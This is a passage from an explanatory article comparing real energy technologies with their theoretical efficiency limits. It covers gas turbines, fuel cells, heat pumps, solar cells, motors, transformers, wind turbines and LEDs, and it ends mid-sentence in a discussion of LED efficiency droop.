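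The largest avoidable losses are in the path of the hot gas. The gas would otherwise destroy the turbine blades, so engineers cool them with air from the compressor. *Efficiency Enhancement in Pressure Gain Combustion Combined Cycle Gas Turbine* (Dubey, Sorce and Massardo, 2025) cites calculations in which cooling takes 15 to 18 per cent of the air at 1,700 °C. The cooling air also dilutes the hot gas, which is about 110 degrees cooler when it reaches the first rotating blades than when it left the combustor.

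GE built turbines cooled by steam in closed channels instead, which reduced this drop to about 45 degrees. Several studies estimate that such cooling raises plant efficiency by about two points, but it makes the plant slower to start, and GE no longer sold these turbines by 2013. Ceramic blades that need little cooling would avoid the problem. In *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (Turbomachinery International, 2013), Gülen calls them by far the most potent possible improvement.

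Other parts offer less to gain. Modern compressors are at least 93 per cent efficient by the usual measure for their stages, slightly above the 92.5 per cent that Gülen cited in 2013 as one estimate of the limit. Steam hotter than 600 °C would make better use of the exhaust but needs costly alloys. Raising the gas temperature to 1,700 °C, with slightly more compression, would lift the ideal efficiency of the whole plant only from 76 to 77 per cent and would sharply increase the formation of polluting nitrogen oxides.

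Designers can also reduce the loss from combustion by burning the fuel in a closed space. In today's turbines, the gas expands freely as it burns, so its pressure doesn't rise. In a closed space, its pressure rises along with its temperature, so the compressor needs to do less work. Dubey and colleagues modelled a plant with this kind of combustion and closed steam cooling, and its efficiency rose from 62.6 to 67.2 per cent, which would save about 7 per cent of the fuel. The version they consider most practical gained 2.9 percentage points. However, the fuel burns in explosions that produce a pulsating flow, while turbines work best with a steady one, and large losses in the combustor could cancel the benefit.

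Hans Holzwarth built an "explosion" turbine on this principle in Germany in the early 1900s. Gülen sees significant potential in the method, so his claim that nothing can be done about the combustion loss applies to steady burning rather than to all combustion.

*Analysis of a High Efficiency Low Emissions Chemical Gas Turbine System* models a turbine that burns its fuel in two stages, with too little air in the first. The lack of oxygen protects carbon-composite blades, allowing them to work in gas at 1,500 to 1,800 °C. The calculated efficiency is up to 5 per cent higher than that of a conventional combined cycle.

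Gas turbines have improved mostly because their ideal efficiency rose, not because they got closer to it. The first commercial gas turbine for electricity, installed in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, in 1939, ran at about 540 °C and was 17.4 per cent efficient, which was already 56 per cent of the ideal for its temperatures. The 1,600 °C turbine in Gülen's example reaches 71 per cent of a much higher ideal.

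Forecasts about gas turbines have a mixed record. In *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?*, Gülen wrote in 2015 that 63 per cent net efficiency seemed to be the upper limit for the next 15 to 20 years. Keadby 2 passed that figure within nine years, though only just if its result is gross rather than net. Gülen himself had warned readers about expert opinion, citing a committee that in 1941 thought gas turbines hardly feasible for aircraft, although jet fighters were flying three years later.

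### Engines at maximum power

An engine at the Carnot limit would produce no power. Heat flows only from a hotter body to a cooler one, and heat flowing across any temperature difference creates entropy, so the engine would have to take in heat infinitely slowly.

A simple model shows the compromise between power and efficiency. Suppose heat flows from the source into an otherwise perfect engine through a wall, at a rate proportional to the difference in temperature. If the engine receives the heat at temperature T, its power is proportional to

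(Th − T)(1 − Tc/T).

When T is close to Th, the engine is efficient but receives little heat. When T is close to Tc, it receives plenty but converts almost none of it. The power is greatest at T = √(ThTc), where the efficiency is

1 − √(Tc/Th).

This is the Curzon–Ahlborn formula, named after the two physicists who published it in 1975, although others had derived it in the 1950s. For temperatures of 1,600 °C and 15 °C, it gives an efficiency of 61 per cent. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014) recounts that Curzon and Ahlborn called their result "an accurate guide to the best performance of real heat engines".

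Esposito and colleagues list the temperatures and measured efficiencies of real power stations, which fall on both sides of the formula:

| Plant | Carnot limit | Curzon–Ahlborn | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B (nuclear) | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Heysham (nuclear) | 60% | 37% | 40% |
| West Thurrock (coal) | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| Calder Hall (nuclear) | 49% | 29% | 19% |

A plant can exceed the efficiency given by the formula because its owner pays for fuel and equipment and has no reason to extract the most power from a given wall. Larger heat exchangers cost more to build but waste less, because the same heat flows across a smaller temperature difference. The formula also depends on how the engine loses energy. Esposito and colleagues found that engines running slowly enough to have small losses can have an efficiency at maximum power anywhere between ηC/2 and ηC/(2 − ηC), where ηC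 is the Carnot limit. For the gas turbine's temperatures, that is between 42 and 73 per cent.

*Fundamental aspects of steady-state conversion of heat to work at the nanoscale* (2016) notes that if two engines in series each work at the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency, the pair also has exactly the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency for the whole temperature range. Adding a steam turbine therefore doesn't by itself explain how Keadby 2 exceeds 61 per cent.

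### Fuel cells

A fuel cell converts the energy in fuel to electricity without first turning it into heat. The fuel gives up electrons at one electrode, and they flow through a circuit to the other, where oxygen takes them up. The Carnot limit doesn't apply because the cell can work with all its parts at the same temperature, whereas a heat engine needs a temperature difference.

The second law still limits the work a reaction can do to the fall in the chemicals' free energy, the part of their energy that can become work at constant temperature and pressure. For hydrogen at room temperature, this limit is 83 per cent of the higher heating value, or 98 per cent of the lower. For methane, it is almost 100 per cent of the lower heating value.

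*Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the German company Reverion claimed 74.2 per cent efficiency for a pre-series fuel-cell plant running on biogas. The claim doesn't conflict with the second law, and a professor at the Technical University of Munich, where the company originated, called the result impressive. But the announcement names no independent tester or test standard, and doesn't specify which heating value the company used or whether the figure is net. The figure remains a company claim until someone else confirms it. It also can't replace Keadby 2's combined-cycle record, because Reverion's plant is of a different kind.

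Reverion aims for 80 per cent. If its current figure is accurate, perfecting every part of the gas-turbine plant described above, without changing its peak temperature or compression, would make it less than two percentage points more efficient than Reverion's existing fuel cell.

### Heat pumps

A heat pump is a heat engine in reverse, so the same entropy argument limits the heat it can deliver per unit of work to

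Th / (Th − Tc).

A heat pump that heats water to 60 °C when it is 10 °C outside can deliver at most 333 K/50 K, or 6.7, units of heat for each unit of electricity. One that delivers three units reaches 45 per cent of this limit and has a headroom of 2.2.

Part of the loss comes from the heat exchangers. The fluid inside the pump must be colder than the outdoor air to absorb heat from it, and hotter than the water to release heat into it. A difference of five degrees on each side reduces the limit from 6.7 to 5.6. Larger exchangers narrow these differences, as they do in a power station.

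Changing the heating system can help more than improving the heat pump. Underfloor heating spreads the heat over a large area, so it can use water at 35 °C, for which the limit is 12.3. Air conditioners work across even smaller temperature differences and can be further from their limits. With a room at 27 °C and 35 °C outside, the limit is 37.5 units of heat removed per unit of electricity, and the best machine in Paoli and Cullen's survey removes 8.5.

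A gas boiler provides about one unit of heat for each unit of energy in the gas. If the gas is instead burned in a power station that is 64 per cent efficient, and the electricity runs a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, each unit of energy in the gas provides 1.9 units of heat, before losses in the grid.

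## Solar cells and the Shockley–Queisser limit

Under the Shockley–Queisser limit, a solar cell with a single band gap can convert at most about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. The limit for silicon is slightly lower, and the best silicon cells are now within 4 per cent of it. Cells that stack several materials have passed both limits.

### Why a single band gap wastes energy

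A photon with more energy than the band gap can free an electron in a semiconductor, leaving a vacancy called a hole. The cell's junction, a boundary between two differently treated layers, lets electrons leave on one side and holes on the other, so the electrons have to travel through an external circuit to reach the holes.

Silicon has a band gap of about 1.12 electronvolts, so an infrared photon of 0.9 electronvolts passes straight through. A blue photon of 2.8 electronvolts frees an electron with 1.68 electronvolts of excess energy, which the electron almost instantly loses as heat. A material with a wider gap would waste less of the blue photon's energy but let more of the infrared through, so it would produce a higher voltage and a smaller current.

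Shockley and Queisser's calculation makes five assumptions about the cell and one about the light:

1. The cell has one band gap, and absorbs every photon above it and none below it.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron.
3. The electron loses its excess energy as heat before it leaves the cell.
4. Every freed electron reaches the circuit unless it falls back into a hole first.
5. An electron that falls back always emits a photon.
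6. The sunlight is not concentrated by lenses or mirrors.

Even an ideal cell must emit some light, because any material that absorbs light of a given colour also emits it. The emission rises about tenfold with every extra 60 millivolts across the cell. At about 1.08 volts, a cell with a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts emits as many photons as it absorbs, so no current flows. It gives the most power at about 0.98 volts, where one freed electron in 40 falls back and emits a photon. The others deliver 0.98 electronvolts each, well below the 1.34 it took to free them.

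A gap of 1.34 electronvolts is the best choice for the standard spectrum of sunlight at ground level. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) gives the limit there as 33.7 per cent. An approximate budget shows where the rest of the energy goes, with silicon for comparison:

| What happens to the energy | Gap of 1.34 eV | Silicon, 1.12 eV |
|---|---|---|
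| Passes through in photons below the gap | 30% | 19% |
| Becomes heat as electrons lose their excess energy | 23% | 32% |
| Lost because the voltage is lower than the gap, and in emitted light | 13% | 16% |
| Becomes electricity | 34% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

Silicon loses less energy to photons that pass through than a material with the ideal band gap would, but it loses more as heat. These differences nearly cancel, so silicon's efficiency limit is less than one percentage point below the ideal material's.

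### Silicon's own limit

The fifth assumption fails for silicon. A freed electron can fall back without emitting a photon, instead passing its energy to another free electron, which loses it as heat. This process, called Auger recombination, occurs even in a flawless crystal. It matters more in silicon than in many other materials because silicon absorbs and emits light weakly. Including it lowers silicon's limit from about 33 to about 29.4 per cent.

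In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a silicon cell with an efficiency of 28.29 per cent. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reports that Germany's Institute for Solar Energy Research Hamelin confirmed the result. It was LONGi's third record of the year, after 28.04 and 28.13 per cent. A company text in Global Times, *28.29%! LONGi sets a new world record for crystalline silicon cell efficiency*, puts the cell at 96.2 per cent of the theoretical limit, which implies a limit of about 29.4 per cent.

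Steps this small are hard to measure. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists LONGi's January 2025 record as 27.8 ± 0.4 per cent, while the gain from April to September 2026 was only 0.16 points. Comparisons within one laboratory are more reliable than the 0.4-point margin suggests, but the distance to the limit remains uncertain by a few tenths of a point.

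The same tables show which losses engineers have removed. They include a silicon cell from the University of New South Wales that reached 25.0 per cent in 1999:

| | 1999 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current per square centimetre | 42.7 mA | 42.64 mA |
| Voltage with no current flowing | 0.706 V | 0.745 V |
| Fill factor | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| Efficiency | 25.0% | 27.8% |

The fill factor is the cell's maximum power divided by the product of its highest current and its highest voltage. The current did not improve in 26 years. All the progress came from the voltage and the fill factor, as engineers reduced electrical resistance and the recombination of electrons with holes at the surfaces and contacts.

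Using the wrong limit would make silicon look much further from its limit than it is. LONGi (2026) gave 33.7 per cent as the limit for single-junction silicon, but that is the limit for an ideal material with a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts and no Auger recombination. The best silicon cell has a headroom of 1.04, which would rise to 1.19 if 33.7 per cent were used as the limit.

The most efficient single-junction cell in Green and colleagues' tables is a gallium arsenide cell from 2018, at 29.1 per cent. Gallium arsenide emits light much more readily than silicon, so its limit is close to 33.7 per cent. It is also far more expensive than silicon.

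### Two band gaps in one cell

A tandem cell avoids the first assumption by using two band gaps. In the leading design, a thin film of perovskite lies on top of a silicon cell. Perovskites are a family of crystals with a band gap that engineers can adjust, for example by changing the ratio of iodine to bromine. With a gap of about 1.7 electronvolts, the film absorbs the more energetic photons and lets the rest through to the silicon. The blue photon of 2.8 electronvolts loses 1.1 electronvolts as heat, instead of 1.68.

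The two layers usually work in series, so their voltages add but the same current flows through both. An earlier LONGi tandem described in pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* produced 1.97 volts, 2.6 times as much as the silicon cell of January 2025. Its current was about half as large, because the layers share the photons. If one layer absorbs too few, it limits the current of the whole cell, so designers have to divide the sunlight evenly.

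Physics World's *Perovskite solar cells reach new milestones for stability and efficiency* gives the first two records below, and PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* the later ones:

| Date | Record for perovskite–silicon tandems | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 32.5% | Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin |
| April 2023 | 33.2% | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology |
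| November 2023 | 33.9% | LONGi |
| June 2024 | 34.6% | LONGi |
| 2025 | 34.85% | LONGi |
| By May 2026 | 35.2% | LONGi |
| July 2026 | 35.5% | LONGi |

The European Solar Test Installation certified the latest figure. *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (pv magazine, 2026) reports a competitor's result only about a quarter of a percentage point lower, so the progress does not depend on one company.

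The 2025 article in pv magazine described LONGi's 34.85 per cent as the first certified efficiency above the 33.7 per cent limit for a two-junction cell. However, pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* lists earlier certified LONGi records of 33.9 and 34.6 per cent, both above that limit.

LONGi and pv Europe put the efficiency limit of tandem cells at up to 43 per cent, which is 1.21 times the efficiency of the best cell. A calculation by Shockley and Queisser's method gives 42 per cent for two ideal band gaps. The limit varies slightly with the spectrum and the materials.

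### More junctions and concentrated sunlight

Adding more band gaps reduces the waste further. The calculated limit in ordinary sunlight is 49 per cent for three junctions and about 68 per cent for an infinite number.

Manufacturers passed 33.7 per cent with such cells long before the first perovskite tandem reached that level. Green and colleagues list a three-junction cell at 37.9 per cent and a five-junction cell at 38.8 per cent, both measured in 2013. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States has since reached 39.5 per cent with three junctions. These cells are made of III–V semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, and are used mainly to power satellites. The researcher Kerem Artuk says in EPFL's *Record efficiency for perovskite-silicon triple-junction solar cells* that III–V cells for space cost around 1,000 times as much per watt as cells for use on Earth.

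Artuk and his colleagues are trying to get similar performance from cheaper materials by putting two perovskite layers on silicon. The efficiency of this design rose from 13 per cent in 2018 to 30.02 per cent in 2026. Its theoretical limit is higher than that of a two-junction tandem, but its efficiency is still more than five percentage points lower. The team had to raise the voltage of the top layer and the current of the middle one, and the current of each added layer has to match the others. *Bilayer approach ramps performance of all-perovskite triple-junction solar cells* (Thipe, 2026) reports 27.3 per cent for a version with three perovskite layers and no silicon.

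Lenses and mirrors avoid the sixth assumption. Focusing 500 times as much sunlight on a cell raises its current 500-fold and its ideal voltage by about 0.16 volts. The efficiency improves because of the extra voltage. At the greatest possible concentration, about 46,000 times, the cell would receive light from every direction as intense as at the sun's surface. The limit would then be just over 40 per cent for one band gap and 86.8 per cent for an infinite number. The record for a concentrator cell is 47.6 per cent, which Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems achieved in 2022 with four junctions. Lenses need a mount that follows the sun, and they work poorly under cloud because they need direct sunlight.

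A designer can get the same extra voltage without a lens by restricting the directions in which the cell emits light. In October 2026, the Institute of Photonic Sciences in Barcelona announced an attempt at this, described in TechRadar's *Scientists announce solar panel breakthrough*. The researchers replaced the transparent front electrode with a very thin layer of silver, which acts partly as a mirror and keeps some of the light in. They think efficiencies close to 43 per cent are possible in theory, but have measured only small gains. A cell that emits in few directions also absorbs from few directions, so a cell near the full theoretical gain would have to follow the sun, as a lens does.

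Another proposed design adds an energy level inside the band gap, so that two low-energy photons can together free one electron. Its calculated efficiency limit is 63.2 per cent under fully concentrated sunlight.

### From laboratory cells to full-size modules

Many efficiency records come from cells smaller than a fingernail. A module, the panel that people put on a roof, also loses energy in the wiring between its cells, in the gaps between them and in its glass. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports results of different sizes from the same edition of the efficiency tables:

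| Material | Cell | Large module |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) |
| Perovskite tandem, larger cell | 34.3% (261 cm²) | |
| Perovskite alone | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) |

The record tandem cell is 25 per cent more efficient than the record silicon cell, but large tandem modules are only 11 per cent more efficient than large silicon ones. Part of the difference probably arises because an even perovskite film is hard to make over a large area. Tiny cells of perovskite without silicon are almost as efficient as silicon cells, but large modules of the same kind are nearly a third less efficient than the tiny cells.

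Even so, the large tandem module has reached 29.4 per cent efficiency, which happens to be the theoretical limit for any silicon module under the same light, however well designed.

Commercial modules are close to these records. PV Tech reports that LONGi launched a silicon module with an efficiency of 25.2 per cent in 2026, 1.2 percentage points below the best module in the tables. In 2023 Physics World put typical commercial silicon cells at 22 to 24 per cent. The same article reported that the British company Oxford PV had made a tandem cell with an efficiency of 28.6 per cent on its production line, so factories can make tandems too.

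### How long tandems last

A solar module has to work outdoors for decades, and manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon modules for 25 years or more. Efficiency records are weak evidence of such durability. Green and colleagues mark their perovskite results as "initial performance" or note that stability was "not investigated".

Heat, moisture and light damage perovskites. Physics World reported in 2023 that perovskite cells could lose around a third of their efficiency after a few hundred hours in sunlight. Better designs had already reduced the damage. One cell kept 95 per cent of its initial efficiency after 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent humidity, and another kept 98.6 per cent after 1,000 hours of operation.

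Tandems have a further problem because their top layer needs a wide band gap, which is usually achieved by mixing iodine and bromine. The two tend to separate under light, which lowers the voltage. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes an additive that slows this separation. With the additive, a tandem of perovskite and an organic semiconductor had a certified efficiency of 28.04 per cent and kept 90 per cent of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light.

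A sunny site receives the equivalent of perhaps 1,500 hours of full sunlight a year, or 37,500 hours in 25 years. That is 60 times as long as the test of the organic tandem, so if light were the only cause of damage, the cell would have to deteriorate 60 times more slowly to keep 90 per cent of its efficiency for 25 years. Outdoor cells also go through daily heating and cooling. None of these tests lasted more than six weeks, and none used a perovskite–silicon tandem, so they don't show how long the record cells would last.

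Durability could easily decide whether tandems are worth buying. A tandem module that starts at 29.4 per cent efficiency and loses a tenth of it is then about as efficient as a new silicon module at 26.4 per cent.

### Headroom at each level

| Design | Limit | Best result | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon cell | 29.4% | 28.29% | 1.04 |
| Silicon module, 1.9 m² | 29.4% | 26.4% | 1.11 |
| Single-junction cell of any material | 33.7% | 29.1% | 1.16 |
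| Perovskite–silicon tandem cell | 43% | 35.5% | 1.21 |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem module, 1.7 m² | 43% | 29.4% | 1.46 |
| Three-junction cell | 49% | 39.5% | 1.24 |
| Any number of junctions | 68% | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Any number of junctions, concentrated sunlight | 86.8% | 47.6% | 1.8 |

A superhuman designer limited to silicon could improve on today's best silicon cell by at most 4 per cent. If the designer could also choose the materials, the number of junctions and the optics, they could in principle triple its efficiency, from 28.29 to 86.8 per cent. Cost would still matter, since falling prices have done more than rising efficiency to spread solar power. Satellites already use III–V cells with efficiencies of up to 37 per cent, and a cheap, durable way to make cells that good could raise the output of an ordinary roof by almost half.

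## Electric motors, transformers, wind turbines and LEDs

Engines and solar cells can turn only part of the heat or sunlight they receive into work, because heat and sunlight carry entropy. Electricity and motion carry none, so no physical law sets an efficiency limit below 100 per cent for an electric motor or for a transformer, which changes the voltage of an electricity supply. Wind turbines are limited to less than 100 per cent by the way air flows around them, and LED lamps by the sensitivity of the human eye.

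### Motors

A motor sends current through copper windings around an iron core. The current creates a magnetic field, which pushes the rotor round. Some of the energy becomes heat on the way:

- **Copper loss.** The windings resist the current. The heat rises with the square of the current, so twice the current produces four times the heat.
- **Iron loss.** The magnetism of the core reverses many times a second, and each reversal takes a little energy. The changing field also drives stray "eddy" currents through the iron. Designers build the core from thin insulated sheets to block them, and halving the thickness of the sheets cuts the eddy loss to about a quarter.
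- **Friction.** The bearings rub, and the rotor and its cooling fan stir the air.

A designer can keep reducing each of these losses, but doing so adds weight, size or expense. Copper wire with twice the cross-section has half the resistance, but it weighs twice as much and takes up more room. Thinner sheets and better steel cost more.

Large motors waste a smaller share of their energy than small ones. If a designer doubles every dimension of a motor but keeps the rotational speed, the magnetic field and the current through each square millimetre of copper the same, the losses rise about eightfold, in line with the volume. The power rises about sixteenfold, because the force on the rotor also rises eightfold and acts at twice the radius, so the share of energy lost halves.

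By this rule, if the best 100-kilowatt motor loses 3.2 per cent, a 56-megawatt one should lose about 0.7 per cent. ABB's record motor loses 0.87 per cent. The rule is rough, partly because large motors often turn more slowly and are harder to cool.

Many motors in use are much less efficient than the best. ABB says large motors of the record holder's type usually average 98.2 to 98.5 per cent efficiency, so the record motor wastes about half as much energy as its peers. ABB also says there is a gap in efficiency standards for motors above 3 megawatts, which by its account convert about a quarter of all the energy used for motion. Among smaller industrial motors, the worst in Paoli and Cullen's survey lose about six times as much energy as the best on sale.

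There is more to gain in weight. Iron saturates at a magnetic field of about two tesla, and copper overheats if the current is too dense. Superconducting windings have no resistance to a steady current, so they can be smaller and create stronger fields than iron can carry. This could make motors such as NASA's *HEMM* much lighter.

But a superconductor has to stay cold, and the Carnot limit sets the minimum power its refrigerator needs. In surroundings at 300 kelvins, a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 watts to remove one watt of heat at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At 20 kelvins it needs 14 watts, and real refrigerators need several times more. Superconductors also lose some energy when carrying alternating current. A cheap superconductor that worked at room temperature would need no refrigerator, and no known physical law rules out such a material for a designer to find.

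### Transformers

A transformer has two windings on one iron core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing field drives a current in the other winding. Nothing moves, so almost all the loss is in the copper windings and the iron core.

The copper loss depends on the load, but the iron loss continues whenever the transformer is switched on. Take a transformer that can deliver 1,000 kilowatts, with an iron loss of 1 kilowatt and a copper loss of 9 kilowatts at full load:

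| Power delivered | Copper loss | Iron loss | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 9 kW | 1 kW | 99.0% |
| 333 kW | 1 kW | 1 kW | 99.4% |
| 50 kW | 0.02 kW | 1 kW | 98.0% |

A transformer is most efficient at the load where its core and winding losses are equal. One that serves a few streets usually runs well below full load, so its owner gains most from a better core.

ASAP, an American group that campaigns for efficiency standards, says that distribution transformers usually lose less than 1 to 3 per cent of the energy they carry. Larger transformers are again more efficient, and the largest ones, at power stations, lose well under half a per cent. Small improvements still add up, because almost all electricity passes through at least one transformer.

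ASAP identifies amorphous metal cores as the biggest opportunity. Amorphous metal has no regular crystal structure, which makes its magnetism easier to reverse. Manufacturers also cast it in very thin ribbons, which reduces eddy currents. If such a core cut the iron loss in the example by two thirds, the total loss at 333 kilowatts would fall by a third.

Engineers have known how to make amorphous metal cores for decades, but limited supply has held back their use. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024) sets new standards for distribution transformers, which take effect in 2029. According to T&D World's *DOE Finalizes Energy Efficiency Standards For Distribution Transformers*, the department first proposed a rule that would have moved about 95 per cent of the market to amorphous metal. The final rule lets about 75 per cent of the market keep conventional steel,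 and saves only 10 per cent of the energy used by transformers now on the market. Utility Dive reports that the United States had just one producer of amorphous cores. A superhuman designer would help mainly by making the metal cheaper to produce.

### Why a wind turbine cannot stop the wind

A wind turbine takes energy from the air by slowing it down. Slowing the air only slightly would capture little energy, but taking all the energy would stop the air behind the rotor and block the air that followed. The Betz limit is the largest fraction of the wind's energy that a turbine can capture between these extremes, and its derivation needs only the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

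Suppose the wind arrives at speed v, passes the rotor at speed u and leaves at speed w, and m kilograms of air pass through each second.

1. The air loses momentum at the rate m(v − w), which is the force it exerts on the rotor. The power is the force times the speed of the air at the rotor, m(v − w)u.
2. This must equal the energy that the air loses each second, ½m(v² − w²).
3. The two expressions are equal only if u = (v + w)/2, so half of the slowing happens before the air reaches the rotor.

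Queen Mary University of London writes the speed at the rotor as (1 − a)v, where a is the fraction by which the air has slowed there. The power coefficient, the share of the wind's power that the rotor extracts, is then

4a(1 − a)².

The power coefficient is also the product of two simpler quantities, the share of the oncoming air that goes through the rotor and the share of that air's energy that the rotor takes:

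| Wind speed behind the rotor | Air that goes through | Energy taken from that air | Power coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 33% | 67% | 89% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A wind turbine can extract at most 16/27, or 59.3 per cent, of the wind's kinetic energy, which happens when the air leaves at a third of its original speed. *Modeling and control of modern wind turbine systems* (2017) notes that this limit applies whatever technology the turbine uses.

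Modern wind turbines reach a power coefficient of about 50 per cent, according to *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature Selection* (2026). The theoretical limit is 1.19 times as high. The gap is mainly due to drag on the blades, air slipping round their tips, and the spin the rotor gives to the air behind it.

Two recent theoretical papers question whether the Betz limit of 59.3 per cent is correct. The usual derivation assumes that the air behind the rotor doesn't mix with the faster air around it. *Generalised actuator disk theory* (2025) includes turbulent mixing and finds a maximum slightly above 59.3 per cent, because the surrounding air speeds up the slowed air behind the rotor.

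Morton (2026) proposes a much larger revision in *A wind turbine efficiency limit higher than the Lanchester (Betz) limit*. He includes the spin of the air and calculates a maximum of 78 per cent, which would make the headroom 1.56. Standard analyses give a reason to doubt this, since they find that spin lowers the maximum by carrying energy away. Morton's figure is also only a calculation, and ordinary turbines fall far short of it.

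### Longer blades and taller towers

The power of a turbine is

½ × Cp × ρ × A × v³,

where Cp is the power coefficient, ρ the density of the air, A the area that the blades sweep and v the wind speed. Betz's result limits only Cp. Designers have gained far more from A and v.

The US Department of Energy's *Land-Based Wind Market Report 2024* (2024) gives an average rotor diameter of 133.8 metres for turbines installed in the United States in 2023, up 178 per cent from 1998–99, when the average was therefore about 48 metres. By 2024 the average had reached 137 metres, according to *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update* (Wiser, Millstein and colleagues, 2025), so the rotor's swept area had grown about eightfold since 1998–99.

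Over the same period, the average hub height rose from about 57 to 106 metres. Wind is faster higher up because the ground slows the air near it. A common rule of thumb is that wind speed rises with the seventh root of height, which makes the wind 9 per cent faster at the new height. Wind power depends on the cube of the speed, so each square metre of rotor area receives about 31 per cent more. Together, the larger area and greater height increased the wind power reaching the rotor more than tenfold, whereas a perfect rotor would add at most 19 per cent to today's output.

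In practice, a rotor at the Betz limit would add less. A 137-metre rotor with a power coefficient of 50 per cent produces 3.5 megawatts, the average rating of the generators installed in 2024, in a wind of about 9.2 metres per second. In stronger winds, the turbine turns its blades to let the extra energy pass. A rotor of the same size at the Betz limit would reach full power at 8.7 metres per second and have no advantage above 9.2.

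Rotors have also grown faster than generators. Turbines from 1998–99 had about 390 watts of generator capacity per square metre of rotor area, and those from 2024 had about 240. A generator that is small relative to its rotor runs at full power more often, which raises the turbine's capacity factor (its annual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year). Wiser and colleagues report that projects built in 2023 had a capacity factor of 37.5 per cent in 2024, compared with 34 per cent for the whole fleet.

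Weight and transport make it harder to keep enlarging rotors. Doubling a blade's length quadruples the area it sweeps, but scaling up every dimension equally makes it eight times as heavy. Lighter materials and better shapes have kept the weight below that, though long blades are still hard to move by road. *Land Based Wind*, from NLR (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), predicts that typical American rotors will be 148 to 196 metres in diameter by 2035. The largest would sweep more than twice the area of the 2023 average.

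### Turbines in a farm

The Betz limit applies to a turbine standing alone, but in a wind farm one turbine often stands in the slowed air behind another. Air at a third of its original speed carries only a twenty-seventh of the power per square metre. The slowed air regains speed as it mixes with faster air from above and the sides, so developers leave several hundred metres between turbines.

A turbine that does the best for itself can therefore reduce the output of the farm. Suppose two ideal turbines of the same size stand one behind the other, too close for the air to recover:

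| Setting of the front turbine | Front | Rear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for itself (a = 1/3) | 59.3% | 2.2% | 61.5% |
| Best for the pair (a = 1/5) | 51.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |

The front turbine loses 14 per cent of its output, but the pair's combined output rises by 4 per cent. Operators can also turn the front turbines slightly away from the wind so that the slow air they leave misses the turbines behind. Finding the best settings for a hundred turbines in a changing wind is harder than designing one blade, and a better designer might gain more from it.

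In very large wind farms, the supply of fresh wind from above sets a further limit. *Two-scale momentum theory for very large wind farms* (Nishino, 2016) calculates that this limit depends mainly on the ratio of rotor area to land area, divided by a measure of the land's natural friction. When turbines are sparse, each can approach the Betz limit. With more turbines, the best possible power coefficient of each one falls, and the farm's power per square kilometre levels off at a maximum that better rotors could not exceed.

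### The limit for white light

An LED works like a solar cell in reverse. Electrons fall across a band gap and release energy as photons. Engineers measure a lamp's output in lumens, which weight each colour by the eye's sensitivity to it. One watt of green light at 555 nanometres gives 683 lumens, the most of any colour. A watt of red light at 620 nanometres gives about 260, and a watt of blue at 450 only about 26.

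A perfect green lamp would thus give 683 lumens per watt, but it would make everything look green or black. White light that shows colours well must include red and blue. The US Department of Energy's *2022 Solid-State Lighting* (2022) puts the maximum for such light, if all the electricity becomes light, at about 414 lumens per watt. Raising a lamp's score on the standard scale of how faithfully it shows colours from 80 to 90 out of 100 lowers this maximum by about 10 per cent, and in practice the loss is 15 to 20 per cent.

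Manufacturers sell LEDs to lamp makers as packages, each with one or more chips in a housing. LEDinside's *Ultra-efficient LEDs* reports that the manufacturer ams OSRAM announced a package in 2025 for which it claims up to 235 lumens per watt at a colour score of 80. That is 57 per cent of the maximum, a headroom of 1.76. The best packages have improved slowly. LEDs Magazine reported 220 lumens per watt for a Samsung package in 2017 and 235 for its successor in 2021.

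### Where LEDs lose light

Most white LEDs contain a blue chip covered with phosphors, materials that absorb blue light and emit yellow and red. A blue photon has 2.76 electronvolts of energy and a red one 2.0, so even a perfect phosphor loses 27 per cent of that energy when it turns blue light into red. Red phosphors also emit some deep red that the eye hardly sees. The Department of Energy estimates a practical maximum of about 250 lumens per watt for this design.

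A lamp that mixes light from red, green, blue and amber chips needs no phosphor. The department thinks such a lamp could produce about 330 lumens per watt, but in 2020 the figure was only 138, because green and amber chips were much less efficient than blue ones. *Efficiency Improvement Progress in Green, Yellow and Red III Nitride LEDs* reports that commercial green LEDs can now turn more than 60 per cent of electrons into emitted photons at their peak. It attributes their weakness mainly to "droop", a fall in efficiency at high current that affects green chips more than blue ones.

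A simple model explains the shape of droop. If n is the density of free electrons in the chip, the share of electrons that produce light is

Bn² / (An + Bn² + Cn³),

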